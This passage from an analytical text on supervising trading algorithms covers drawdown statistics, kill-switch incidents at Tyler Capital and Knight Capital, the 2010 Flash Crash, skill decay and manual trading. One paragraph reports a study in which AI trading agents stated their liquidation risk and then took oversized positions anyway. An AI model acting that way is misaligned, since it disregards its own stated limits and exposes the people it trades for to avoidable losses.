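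Treating each trade as separate from the last protected screen traders from thinking they were on a lucky streak. A trader who supervises an algorithm needs the same protection, but he can't forget yesterday's trades, because only the record can show whether the strategy is still working. Zaloom's traders also needed to pay attention to the present because they made every trade themselves, but a supervisor who responds to every moment is over-adjusting.

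### What a losing run can show

Some strategies make patience especially hard. Seyfert describes strategies that lose a little in normal times and make a large profit in rare events, so the trader mostly watches them lose.

Suppose such a strategy loses $1,000 on 95 percent of days and gains $30,000 on the other 5 percent. Its average profit is 0.05 × $30,000 − 0.95 × $1,000, or $550 a day. A former algorithmic trader whom Seyfert quotes estimated that a loss drains a person twice as much as an equal gain encourages him. If so, with losses counted double, the average day would feel like a loss of $400.

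Now suppose that competitors have copied the strategy, so the large gain comes on only 1 percent of days. The strategy now loses an average of $690 a day, but its results on nearly every day are the same as before. The chance of 20 losing days in a row is 36 percent if the strategy is sound and 82 percent if it is broken. A trader who started 90 percent sure it was sound should still be about 80 percent sure after those 20 losses. He should think it more likely broken than sound only after 54 losses in a row, which would cost $54,000.

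He could compromise by halving the position after ten straight losses and restoring it after the next gain. That would reduce the sound strategy's average profit from $550 to about $385 a day, and the broken one's average loss from $690 to about $378. Halving the position therefore helps only if the strategy is broken, and the losing run is poor evidence of whether it is.

Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, work out how long a drawdown (a fall in total profit from its previous peak) has to last before it becomes suspicious. They measure a strategy's quality by its Sharpe ratio, which is roughly its average yearly profit divided by how much that profit varies. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 that has run for ten years has a 5 percent chance of being in a drawdown that has lasted seven years or more.

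They found that the length of drawdown with only a 5 percent chance is close to this many years:

2.14 / (Sharpe ratio)²

The limit is just over two years for a ratio of 1 and about six months for a ratio of 2. If the formula also held for a ratio of 10, well above the values discussed, the limit would be less than six trading days. The dilemma is therefore much worse for slow or uneven strategies than for fast ones that make money on most days. *Two centuries of trend following* (2014) examines a slow strategy that buys whatever has been rising and sells whatever has been falling. With a ratio of 0.7, its typical drawdown lasts two years, and four years is not exceptional.

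When a drawdown passes the 5 percent limit, Rej and colleagues see three possible explanations. The strategy may have had bad luck, the manager may have overestimated it, or losing spells may last longer than the model predicts. Their test cannot distinguish bad luck from overestimation. They still recommend erring on the side of caution, although they think managers and investors underestimate how bad a normal drawdown can be.

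### Remedies and how they fail

Traders try to protect themselves by writing down stopping rules in advance, running several strategies at once, and starting with small amounts of money.

A written rule lets the trader decide how to respond to losses while he is calm. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) offers a table to keep beside the live display of profits and losses. A manager looks up the strategy's assumed Sharpe ratio and how long it has been running, and finds how large a loss should lead him to lower his estimate of the strategy or cut it. A sound strategy would exceed the warning levels one time in ten, so a manager who follows the rule will sometimes downgrade or cut a good strategy.

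The imaginary strategy with rare gains shows how much depends on the level the trader chooses:

| Rule | Average time until it stops the sound strategy | Average time until it stops the broken one | Average loss on the broken one by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 20 losing days in a row | 36 trading days | 22 trading days | $15,000 |
| Stop after 60 losing days in a row | 414 trading days | 83 trading days | $57,000 |

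The stricter rule saves about $42,000 on a broken strategy, but it typically stops a sound one in less than two months. No threshold avoids this trade-off. A trader can do better only with other evidence, such as news that a competitor is doing the same thing or a check showing that the algorithm's orders don't match its design.

A trader can also ignore a rule he wrote himself. Some of the AI agents that Barton and colleagues studied calculated, before trading, how far the price could move against them before the exchange closed their position by force. They then took positions as large as they otherwise would have. The exchange closed their positions by force in 5.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.2 percent when agents had not stated the figure. These agents are weak evidence about people, but a person can also write down a danger and carry on. A hard limit prevents this, but it also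 stops the trader when he has a good reason to continue.

Running several strategies makes each one's losses a smaller part of the day's result, and a trader with ten algorithms has less reason to get attached to any one. But he will have to decide more often whether to stop one. If ten unrelated strategies are all sound, and each has a one in ten chance of passing its warning level, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. A good overall result can also hide a broken strategy, and strategies that seemed unrelated may all lose money at once in a crisis.

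Starting small limits the money lost to mistakes and gives the trader time to get used to a strategy's losses before they matter. However, small orders hardly move prices, so a strategy that makes money with 100 shares may lose money with 100,000. A short trial may also reveal little about a strategy with rare gains, since even a sound one has a 36 percent chance of producing no gain in 20 days. Finally, a trader who stays calm after losing $1,000 may not do so after losing $1 million.

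### Seyfert's defence of attachment

Seyfert thinks Borch and Lange's account is incomplete. He agrees that traders worry and have to resist the urge to intervene. But he argues that a trader's bond with the system also makes supervision possible, so a firm should not treat it only as a feeling to control.

Seyfert's argument depends on a distinction between emotion and affect. An emotion, such as anxiety, belongs to a particular person. Affect is a relation that attracts people and things to each other or drives them apart, whether or not anyone names the feeling. The curved screens, the regular path of the trader's eyes and the steam-engine sound for a large sale all draw the trader into the trading system. On this view, a trader who kept the cool distance that the handbooks recommend would lose his feel for what the system was doing.

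Seyfert also traces traders' attachment to their machines back to the stock ticker, which appeared in 1867 and fascinated traders with its clatter and endless paper tape. Screens later absorbed traders too, but only visually. Automated trading added sounds, and Seyfert calls the result a symbiosis.

The ticker is an awkward example for him because traders became so fascinated by it that they neglected to use the information it printed, so a strong bond is evidently not always useful. His better evidence is the head of trading who heard the signal for a large sale and jumped up to check it, though a dull but reliable alarm might have worked as well.

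The two sides are fairly close. Borch and Lange had themselves argued, with Bondo Hansen, that high-frequency traders tune their bodies to their algorithms. They warn mainly about attachment to the success of one algorithm, while Seyfert describes attachment to the whole system of screens, sounds and software. A trader could be absorbed in the system and still be willing to switch off any part of it. He could also feel close to the software but cut off from the market. *Why would you buy an electric car on jetski friday* describes options traders whose relationship with their markets was frayed and unreliable.

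A firm could test the two views against each other by having traders supervise algorithms in a simulator. Some traders would have the usual sounds and screens, and others only plain alerts. Some would supervise an algorithm they had written, and others one written by a colleague. Some of the algorithms would be working properly but on a losing run, and others would have a hidden fault. If Seyfert is right, the more absorbed traders should notice more faults, and notice them sooner, without changing the working algorithms more often. If attachment mainly gets in the way, the more absorbed traders should make more needless changes, and traders should be slower to stop a faulty algorithm if they wrote it themselves.

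Neither Seyfert nor Borch and Lange made such a comparison. It could well show that absorbed traders both catch more faults and meddle more. In that case, a firm might do best to keep its steam engine and siren sounds but require a second person's agreement before a trader changes a setting after a loss.

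## Deciding to stop a running algorithm

A trader who has learned not to meddle with an algorithm must still recognize when to switch it off. The last resort is the kill switch, a control that cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops its algorithms from trading. Pressing it takes a moment, but someone must first notice a problem, diagnose it, and get the authority to stop trading, and afterward confirm that the orders are gone.

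The outcome depends heavily on how long people spend diagnosing the problem before they stop the algorithm. A trader who stops it at once may shut down a working algorithm unnecessarily, and the firm still holds whatever position it had built up, but investigating first leaves a possibly faulty algorithm running. In February 2017, staff at a London firm investigated for up to half an hour before stopping the algorithm. At Knight Capital in 2012, staff investigated while their software went on trading for 45 minutes. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, many algorithms stopped automatically before anyone had investigated.

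### A cut cable at Tyler Capital

The London firm was Tyler Capital, which has about 50 staff and trades futures with its own money, using algorithms that learn their strategies from data. For *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022), Min and Borch interviewed 18 of its people, visited three times and read 324 pages of internal documents. Their interviews began in November 2017, after the February outage, so they reconstructed it from records and people's memories.

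Tyler's trading computers stood in CME's data centre near Chicago, and staff in London monitored them over a high-speed network. The network company had placed its two transatlantic cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both. A ship dragging its anchor nevertheless cut both cables. The algorithms could carry on trading, but staff in London could no longer follow the algorithms' orders closely.

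The firm learned from an automatic alert that it had lost its monitoring. Its written procedure for such incidents put the head of trading in charge, so nobody had to argue about authority. He worked with the firm's engineers, the network company and CME to find the cause of the outage and judge how serious it was. He also switched on a slower monitoring tool that CME provided, decided that it was not good enough, and used the kill switch. All this took about 30 minutes from the alert.

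Confirming that all was well took much longer. When the network came back about 12 hours later, staff checked the whole system, reconciled every order, and kept a backup network running for another 12 hours. They also reviewed how well they had responded.

Trading firms routinely use the kill switch when they are losing too much money, according to Min and Borch. Tyler, however, used it when nothing had gone wrong with its trading. The head of trading could have chosen to carry on with the slower tool, and a less cautious firm might reasonably have done so.

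In autumn 2018, Tyler hired an American law firm to run a simulated disaster followed by a mock court case. In the simulation, several failures made Tyler's strategies interact, build up large positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was not working. Staff had to loosen some of the controls to make this happen. The lawyers judged Tyler's protections "extremely strong", and Tyler tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards. The result is somewhat reassuring, but an exercise can only test failures that somebody has thought of. Few people would have thought of one anchor cutting two distant cables.

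### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure on August 1, 2012, is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in a router, software that split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted how many shares of a parent order had traded, and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone turned Power Peg back on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

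In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly, but the setting started Power Peg on the eighth.

Staff had a chance to notice the problem before trading began. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in, so alert fatigue is a poor explanation.

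When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to customers' orders. They could not quickly identify the cause because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring program showed positions but not their limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers began to run Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. It was natural to suspect the most recent change, and the mistake would have cost Knight little if the staff had disconnected the router first.

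The router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, though the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions. At that rate, a response as slow as Tyler's would have cost about $300 million. Min and Borch make a similar comparison, but they think most firms would act much faster if the trading itself had gone wrong.

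The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Even with that guidance, they would have had to act very quickly. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second and $200 million in under a minute and a half, so even an automatic stop set at the higher amount could have prevented most of the damage.

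Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

### Can careful firms avoid such accidents?

Min and Borch compare two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, from studying the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts of a system affect each other in ways people did not plan and cannot immediately understand. Coupling is tight when a change in one part quickly affects the next, leaving people little time or room to step in. Perrow thought safety devices often made matters worse, because they added interactions or made people overconfident.

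High-reliability theory comes from research on organizations that do dangerous work for long periods with very few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers credit this record to the way people work. Staff look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, closely watch daily operations, and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, the person with the most relevant knowledge takes charge, regardless of rank.

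Tyler's response to the cut cables fits this description well. Knight did nearly the opposite after October 2011, when it lost almost $7.5 million because one of its desks accidentally quoted prices based on test data. It changed the controls for that system without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Perrow's theory explains part of what happened at Knight. The moved counter, the reused setting and the missed server did great damage only in combination, and the attempted repair produced an interaction nobody expected. But the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, so the case is weak evidence that such accidents are inevitable.

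*From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies a third idea from safety research, the Swiss cheese model, to flash crashes. In this model, each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The paper counts trading controls, exchange pauses, regulators and human intervention among the slices. The model suits Knight, where nobody checked the installation, read the e-mails in time or enforced the position limit. It is less helpful for the 2010 crash, when some defences worked as designed and may have made things worse.

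### When many firms stop at once

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, an American mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth $4.1 billion. Prices had already been falling all day. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, give the times of the main events that followed:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins to fall abruptly and loses nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes |
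| 2:45:28 | CME's system automatically pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price begins to recover |
| 2:46 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at $39.98 |
| 2:49 | Accenture trades at one cent |
| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its level before the crash |

High-speed algorithms predicted from the heavy selling that the price would fall further, so they sold too. Falling prices then triggered many firms' risk controls, which reduced or stopped their trading. Other systems stopped because of a data check. High-frequency firms usually trade on fast data feeds bought directly from each exchange, and compare these with a slower public feed that combines data from all the exchanges. If the two disagree, the direct feed may be wrong, so the software pauses trading.

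That afternoon the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were late by an average of only 0.008 seconds, but its data for the public feed were more than 20 seconds late for several stocks. A firm that paused because of this difference was reacting to something close to a false alarm, since the data it traded on were nearly up to date. Its software could not identify which feed had caused the difference. Some human traders were confused and also paused, or moved to other exchanges.

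Min and Borch see a paradox here, because a stop that is prudent for each firm can make a crash worse for all of them. Suppose ten market makers each bid for 100 contracts at every price. An order to sell 1,000 contracts uses up all the bids at one price. If five firms withdraw, the same order uses up the bids at two prices, and if nine withdraw, at ten prices. If each firm's software also stops trading when the price falls by a certain amount, every withdrawal makes the next fall steeper and further withdrawals more likely.

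Stop-loss orders, which close a position automatically once its loss reaches a set level, can have the same effect. One firm's sale lowers the price, which triggers another firm's order. Nobody can see these orders until they are triggered, so a firm cannot know how many others are waiting to sell.

The paradox doesn't make Tyler's decision a bad one, because one medium-sized firm does little harm by leaving a calm market. The danger comes when many firms have the same reason to leave at once.

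### How much the data pauses mattered in 2010

The staffs of the two main American market regulators published their findings on September 30, 2010, after an earlier preliminary report (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). They mainly blamed the large sell order and the market's nervous state, and concluded that the data pauses did not play "a dominant role". MacKenzie later suggested that failed data checks might have shut down many share-trading systems and led to the disorderly trading.

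Min and Borch cite a later version of the paper by Aldrich and colleagues as a challenge to the official view. The 2016 draft supports that challenge only weakly. It examines SPY, a fund that tracks the same share index as the E-mini, and finds that reports of SPY trades reached the public feed with a growing delay, which began at about the same time as the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the reports as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards.

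Late reports may have driven traders out of the market, or heavy trading may have made the reports late. CME's five-second pause came shortly before the labels appeared, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which of them helped prices recover. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations about the delay "preliminary and tenuous". They also studied a different delay, which affected off-exchange trades rather than the New York Stock Exchange's data. They agree with the regulators on the main cause, and think it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the US government accused of spoofing, caused the crash.

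Firms had other reasons to leave. Kirilenko and colleagues, writing on an LSE blog, point out that market makers can bear only limited risk, and found that these firms did not take on large positions relative to that day's selling. A market maker close to its position limit will stop buying even if its data are perfect.

The data pauses probably contributed more to the later part of the crash than to its beginning. The E-mini reached its low at 2:45:28, but Accenture first traded at one cent more than three minutes later, when futures prices were already recovering. Buyers had evidently disappeared from some individual shares, as would happen if share-trading systems had shut down. Firms' records of which check stopped each algorithm, and when, could settle the question, but they are not public.

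### What EU law requires

Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU's rule on algorithmic trading, requires firms to have a kill switch. In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to, including orders from individual traders, desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) calls an effective kill switch essential for managing a firm's risks and keeping markets orderly.

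*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill switch. They must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from cancelling them itself, if the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after a suspension by the exchange or a regulator.

Article 12 does not specify when a firm must use its kill switch or who may press it, and it covers only orders that have not yet traded. At Knight, cancelling the waiting orders would have done little unless someone also stopped the router from sending new ones. A broader EU law requires "effective" controls and continuity plans, but Min and Borch think a firm could formally comply while doing little to make the market more stable. Tyler used its kill switch 11 months before these rules applied.

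### Automatic stops and human decisions

When a fault can do its damage in seconds, the stop has to be automatic. The CME Group reported that just before its automatic pause in 2010, the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. No trader could have diagnosed that in time, so people have to decide beforehand what the software should measure and how large a change should stop trading.

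Supervisors have to weigh the cost of needless stops against the cost of missed ones. In *Computer trading and systemic risk*, Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012) compare market controls with the protection systems of nuclear plants, which can override every other system and shut the plant down. They argue that such systems need targets both for how often they may fail when needed and for how often they may shut down a plant unnecessarily, for example once in ten years. They found no formal way to state how far anyone should trust the controls in financial markets.

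The events of 2010 suggest that a target for each firm's false alarms would not be enough. Suppose 100 firms each have a check that stops trading needlessly on one day in a thousand. If the false alarms are unrelated, the chance that five or more firms stop on the same day is less than one in ten million. But if all the firms check their data against the same public feed, one fault in that feed can stop them all.

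Min and Borch suggest requiring market makers to stay in the market when it is turbulent, as the specialists on the New York floor once had to. A standard agreement for derivatives at the London Stock Exchange requires them to be in the market for only half of a normal trading day, and one at CME Amsterdam excuses them during extreme volatility. A stronger duty would reduce the danger that market makers all leave at once, but it could also force a firm to trade on data it does not trust. Min and Borch accept that it would need exceptions for cases like Tyler's.

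Those cases still need a person. No loss or price limit would have stopped Tyler's algorithms, because the firm had lost only its view of them. The head of trading had to decide how well he needed to see the algorithms to supervise them. An engineer could turn his answer into a rule, such as "stop if the main connection fails for five minutes", which would make the next stop of this kind automatic. But someone has to deal with each new kind of failure before there is a rule for it, and that person can stop the algorithm in time only if they already have the authority to do so without a complete diagnosis.

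## Trading by hand when the algorithm is off

After someone stops an algorithm, the firm may still hold a large position, and its clients may still want prices. A person then has to trade by hand, perhaps for the first time in months and in a bad market. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to handle the rare hard cases without the routine work that would keep him in practice. Bainbridge called this an irony because a more advanced automatic system may depend even more on the skill of the person it was supposed to replace.

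### What fades without practice

Bainbridge thought operators lost both physical and mental skills. A rusty operator overshoots and corrects where an experienced one would move the process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, and he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy control. He also finds it harder to recall knowledge he seldom uses, and he starts without a detailed picture of what the process is doing.

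She also reported a worry that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would never acquire. The same could happen in trading. Former screen traders who now supervise algorithms may be out of practice, but recruits who have only ever supervised algorithms never learned to trade by hand.

Trading by hand takes several skills, which may fade at different rates. Suppose a bank's market-making algorithm for government bonds is off, and a client wants to sell $50 million of them. The trader first has to set a price without the model. If he buys the bonds, he has to decide how much to resell and when, so that he doesn't push the price down. If the screen shows too few buyers, he has to know who else might want the bonds, and know them well enough that they take his call.

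Finding a counterparty may be the easiest of these skills to lose, because it depends on contacts who change jobs and forget the trader, however good his own memory is. He also has fewer chances to make new contacts in bond markets, where, the BIS notes, anonymous screen trading has replaced much of the negotiation by telephone.

Supervising traders get some practice at trading by hand. Seyfert found that they sometimes trade by hand on opportunities that the automated system cannot handle. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, so people may seek out practice that their employer has not planned. But a trader who is unsure about a bargain can leave it alone, whereas he has to act when the algorithm has failed and the firm is losing money on its position.

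### Evidence from pilots and doctors

Researchers have measured skill decay more directly in aviation and medicine. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

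In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced artificial intelligence to help find growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

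If traders resemble the pilots, a supervising trader would still know which button to press but be slow to work out what was happening in the market. But the comparison may not hold. Airline pilots must pass regular simulator checks, which may have preserved some of their skills. The doctors were doing an ordinary examination with one aid missing, whereas a trader usually takes over because the market or the software is behaving abnormally. It is also harder to tell whether a trader has done badly, since a good decision can lose money.

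The trading evidence below shows how people who traded by hand performed when algorithms withdrew or struggled. None of it tracks individual supervising traders' manual skill over time.

### The Swiss franc in January 2015

The most detailed evidence comes from January 15, 2015, when the Swiss National Bank unexpectedly stopped enforcing a minimum exchange rate of 1.20 francs per euro at 9:30 GMT. The franc rose by more than 30 percent within minutes. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018) examined three weeks of currency trading around that date on EBS, an electronic trading platform. The platform's records show whether each side of a trade used a manual or a computer interface, and whether a computer belonged to a bank or to another firm, such as a hedge fund.

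These are the results for trading between euros and francs. "Before" means January 5 to 14.

| | Manual traders | Banks' computers | Other firms' computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of volume for which they supplied the waiting order, before | 38.8% | 54.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, on January 15 | 68.4% | 25.1% | 6.5% |
| Median effective spread on those trades, before | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The same, on January 15 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 1.91 |
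| Estimated share of lasting price changes due to trades they initiated, before | 4.4% | 0.3% | 31.5% |
| The same, on January 15 | 69.2% | 18.1% | 0.9% |

The effective spread measures how far a trade's price was from the middle of the market, in hundredths of a percent. Everyone charged a wider spread that day, but manual traders widened theirs the least. On a €1 million trade, the median spread came to about €92 for manual traders and €191 for the computers of non-bank firms.

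Manual traders may have supplied so many of the waiting orders because they were too slow to cancel them. Slowness cannot explain the last two rows of the table, which include only trades that someone actively initiated. Some of the manual orders may also have come from the Swiss National Bank, buying euros by hand. But when Breedon and colleagues removed the trades that looked like the central bank's, manual traders' share of the waiting orders on January 15 was still 63.9 percent.

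A more likely explanation is that people understood the news better. The market took about 44 seconds to react strongly, long enough for someone to read a short announcement. *Judgment day* (2023), the published version of the study, concludes that the central bank influenced the market more by signalling than by trading, and that human traders could most easily interpret its signals. As in the bond example, this is skill at pricing without a model.

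However, the result is weak evidence against Bainbridge. Manual traders had supplied well over a third of the waiting orders in the days before the shock, so many of them evidently had recent practice. The data do not identify anyone who normally supervised an algorithm and had to take over from it, or show whom the banks' computers were trading for. EBS estimated that about 30 percent of the banks' computer trading passed on customers' orders, and a 2019 version of the paper singles out algorithms that banks ran on behalf of others.

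Five trades of a million euros each also went through that day, within ten seconds, at 0.0015 francs per euro. EBS confirmed that they were traders' errors, and the parties settled them privately. The study excludes these trades and does not report whether anyone typed the price by hand.

On the New York Stock Exchange, some of the market makers who had succeeded the old specialists helped to steady prices during the Flash Crash of 2010. They too were doing their usual job rather than taking over from a machine. When a share's price moved too far too fast, the exchange's rules slowed automatic trading in it, which gave people time to act, an advantage that supervising traders often lack.

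### Back to the telephone in March 2020

When the pandemic reached financial markets in March 2020, many bond traders went back to the telephone. Greenwich Associates' *COVID-19 Impact on FICC Markets* (2020) reports that voice trading rose from 25.5 percent of US government bond volume in February to 42 percent in March. Average daily volume rose by 41 percent at the same time, according to Bloomberg's *Traders Sidelined Robots and Picked Up Phones When Treasury Volume Surged*, which includes instant messages in voice trading.

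These figures show that traders kept using their screens. For every $100 of bonds traded in February, about $141 was traded in March. Electronic trading grew from $74.50 to about $82 and voice trading from $25.50 to about $59. People therefore handled more than four-fifths of the extra volume. Greenwich Associates explain that banks prefer to negotiate large risks by telephone, and that the same trade carried more risk than usual because prices were so volatile.

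The change was more drastic in European corporate bonds. Electronic trading essentially broke down at the worst point, according to a trade association's study described in The Trade's *E-trading in European corporate bond markets broke down at peak of crisis*. Some banks shut down their algorithms completely. Others left them quoting at much wider spreads, but investors said they probably couldn't trade at the prices on the screen. Greenwich Associates adds that banks managed the risk of corporate bonds by hand because their usual software often assumed normal market conditions.

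Other evidence does not show a shift to voice trading in March 2020. For *The Global Dash for Cash*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Barone, Chaboud and colleagues (2022) asked market participants about government bonds in several countries. In Germany, voice trading typically increases under stress, but participants saw no change that month, possibly because so many people were working from home. The DESK's *US Treasuries market picks up the electronic pace due to Covid-19* describes a JPMorgan report that many of the bank's clients, stuck at home, preferred prices on a screen to negotiating by telephone. JPMorgan observed its own clients, while Greenwich estimated the whole market, which may explain why they disagree about American bonds.

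Coalition Greenwich (2021) found that the share of currency traders who used the telephone for trades rose from 45 percent in 2019 to nearly two-thirds in 2020, but the electronic share of volume also rose, from 71 to 73 percent. At the height of the crisis, the use of execution algorithms grew 30 to 50 percent more than total currency trading, according to a BIS figure quoted by Markets Media. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Minutes* (2020) record that some members thought clients preferred an algorithm's steady stream of small trades to the wide spread a bank would charge for taking the whole amount at once, while others saw no clear trend.

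The month's events therefore suggest that people are most useful for finding a counterparty when a trade is large or the screen shows no quotes, and for pricing bonds that seldom trade. They offer much less evidence that people are better than algorithms at executing ordinary orders. Pricing also depended partly on working alongside other traders. Penney reports in *GFXC Discussion on the Operational Challenges to the FX Market* that banks saved their limited trading-floor space for people who made markets in fast-moving currencies, and that a trader working alone found it hard to accept a large risk.

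### Why not just close the position?

A high-frequency firm could reply that it does not need anyone who can trade by hand for hours, because if the algorithm fails, the trader only has to sell what the firm owns, buy back what it owes, and stop trading. Bainbridge would partly agree, since she recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight was a harder case for her because somebody has to keep it under control.

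A firm that trades only its own money can often leave the market, so manual trading is a poor test of supervision at such a firm. A bank whose clients are asking for prices cannot leave so easily. For either kind of firm, closing a position may also be difficult and expensive.

*What Do Quoted Spreads Tell Us About Machine Trading* (Dobrev and Meldrum, 2020), a Federal Reserve note, shows how much timing can matter. On March 13, 2020, the spread on the ten-year US government bond at times swung between one tick (about 1.56 cents per $100 of bonds) and more than ten. Selling $50 million at the best bid would have brought in about $3,900 less than at the middle price when the spread was one tick, and about $39,000 less when it was ten. The true cost would often have been higher, because few buyers were waiting at the best price.

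Dobrev and Meldrum found that trading clustered at moments when spreads were relatively narrow. They inferred that some investors used software that could wait briefly for the order book to refill. A person clicking by hand would have struggled to catch those moments.

If the firm's own algorithm has failed but the exchange and the firm's brokers are working, the trader can give the position to a broker's execution algorithm instead of trading by hand. He then needs to judge how quickly to get out and whether the broker's algorithm suits the conditions, which is close to his normal work. He needs the older skills only if the other algorithms have also withdrawn, or if the position is too large or unusual to trade on screen.

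### Practice and hiring

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that idea seemed laughable. A trading firm could provide the manual practice fairly cheaply by having each trader quote a small quantity by hand for half an hour. Traders would practice execution and some pricing, but only in whatever market was open. A simulator could recreate January 15, 2015, but it would be less useful for teaching a trader whom to call. The disaster exercise at Tyler Capital tested how staff would deal with a runaway system, not how they would trade by hand.

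Drills can also teach the wrong thing. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a problem. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument from automation to training and procedures, which can also worsen the problems they were meant to solve. A trader who has rehearsed a script for a failed data feed may apply it to a different fault that looks similar.

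Firms can hire people who know how to trade by hand instead of keeping their own staff in practice, as long as enough people still trade by hand somewhere, as many did at CME in 2018. But Bloomberg's *Humans Top Bots in Covid Crisis Electronic Bond Trading Test* reports that there are far fewer bond traders than there used to be, partly because of automated pricing.

After March 2020, Greenwich Associates suggested that banks consider reinvesting in voice traders, or at least stop cutting them, but expected technology and home working to compete for the same money. A manual trader is hard to justify in quiet years, when an algorithm does the same work for less. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on operator training, because people rarely need to step in.

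## Why traders want models they can explain

A trader who has to stop an algorithm, or take over its position by hand, needs some idea of why it was making its trades. Someone at the firm could once explain this, because a person had written the strategy. At firms that use machine learning, often no one can, because the software derives its own rules from data.

### From written rules to learned ones

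Borch and Min distinguish first-generation systems, whose rules people write, from second-generation systems, which learn their own rules. Their research on the shift from the first to the second draws on 213 interviews, 94 of them with people at firms that use machine learning, and on observation at one such firm. Borch describes the first generation in ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*. A trader studied the market and proposed a strategy, and programmers turned it into "if… then" code. The algorithm might buy a share when demand for it suddenly rose, then sell it seconds later if the price had gone up.

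Firms began adding second-generation systems in the mid-2010s. People still design the learning software and choose and clean the data, but the system determines what to buy and sell, when, and how much. Roughly, it forecasts a price from past data, compares the forecast with the actual price, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this many times until it has a strategy that no trader proposed.

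Tyler Capital, the London firm that used its kill switch after a ship cut its network cables, trades this way. Its office still had banks of screens and televisions showing different news channels, according to WatersTechnology's *Prop Shop Culture*. But its staff have no written trading rule to compare with what they see on the screens.

Suppose a first-generation algorithm should buy ten contracts when bids outnumber offers by three to one. If it buys when they are equal, the supervising trader knows something is wrong. If a second-generation system does the same, it may have found a real pattern or it may be faulty. The trader can still compare the system's behaviour with its past behaviour, and would notice if it normally made 200 trades an hour and was now making 5,000. He would then know that the behaviour was unusual, but not whether it was a mistake.

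Someone with access to an algorithm's written rules can look up what it should do, but a learned strategy may have no comparable rules to read. Written rules do not guarantee that anyone understands the algorithm, however. People wrote the code that ruined Knight Capital, and its staff could not find the fault in time. Many traders also never see the code they supervise, because firms keep it secret.

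### A feel for the model

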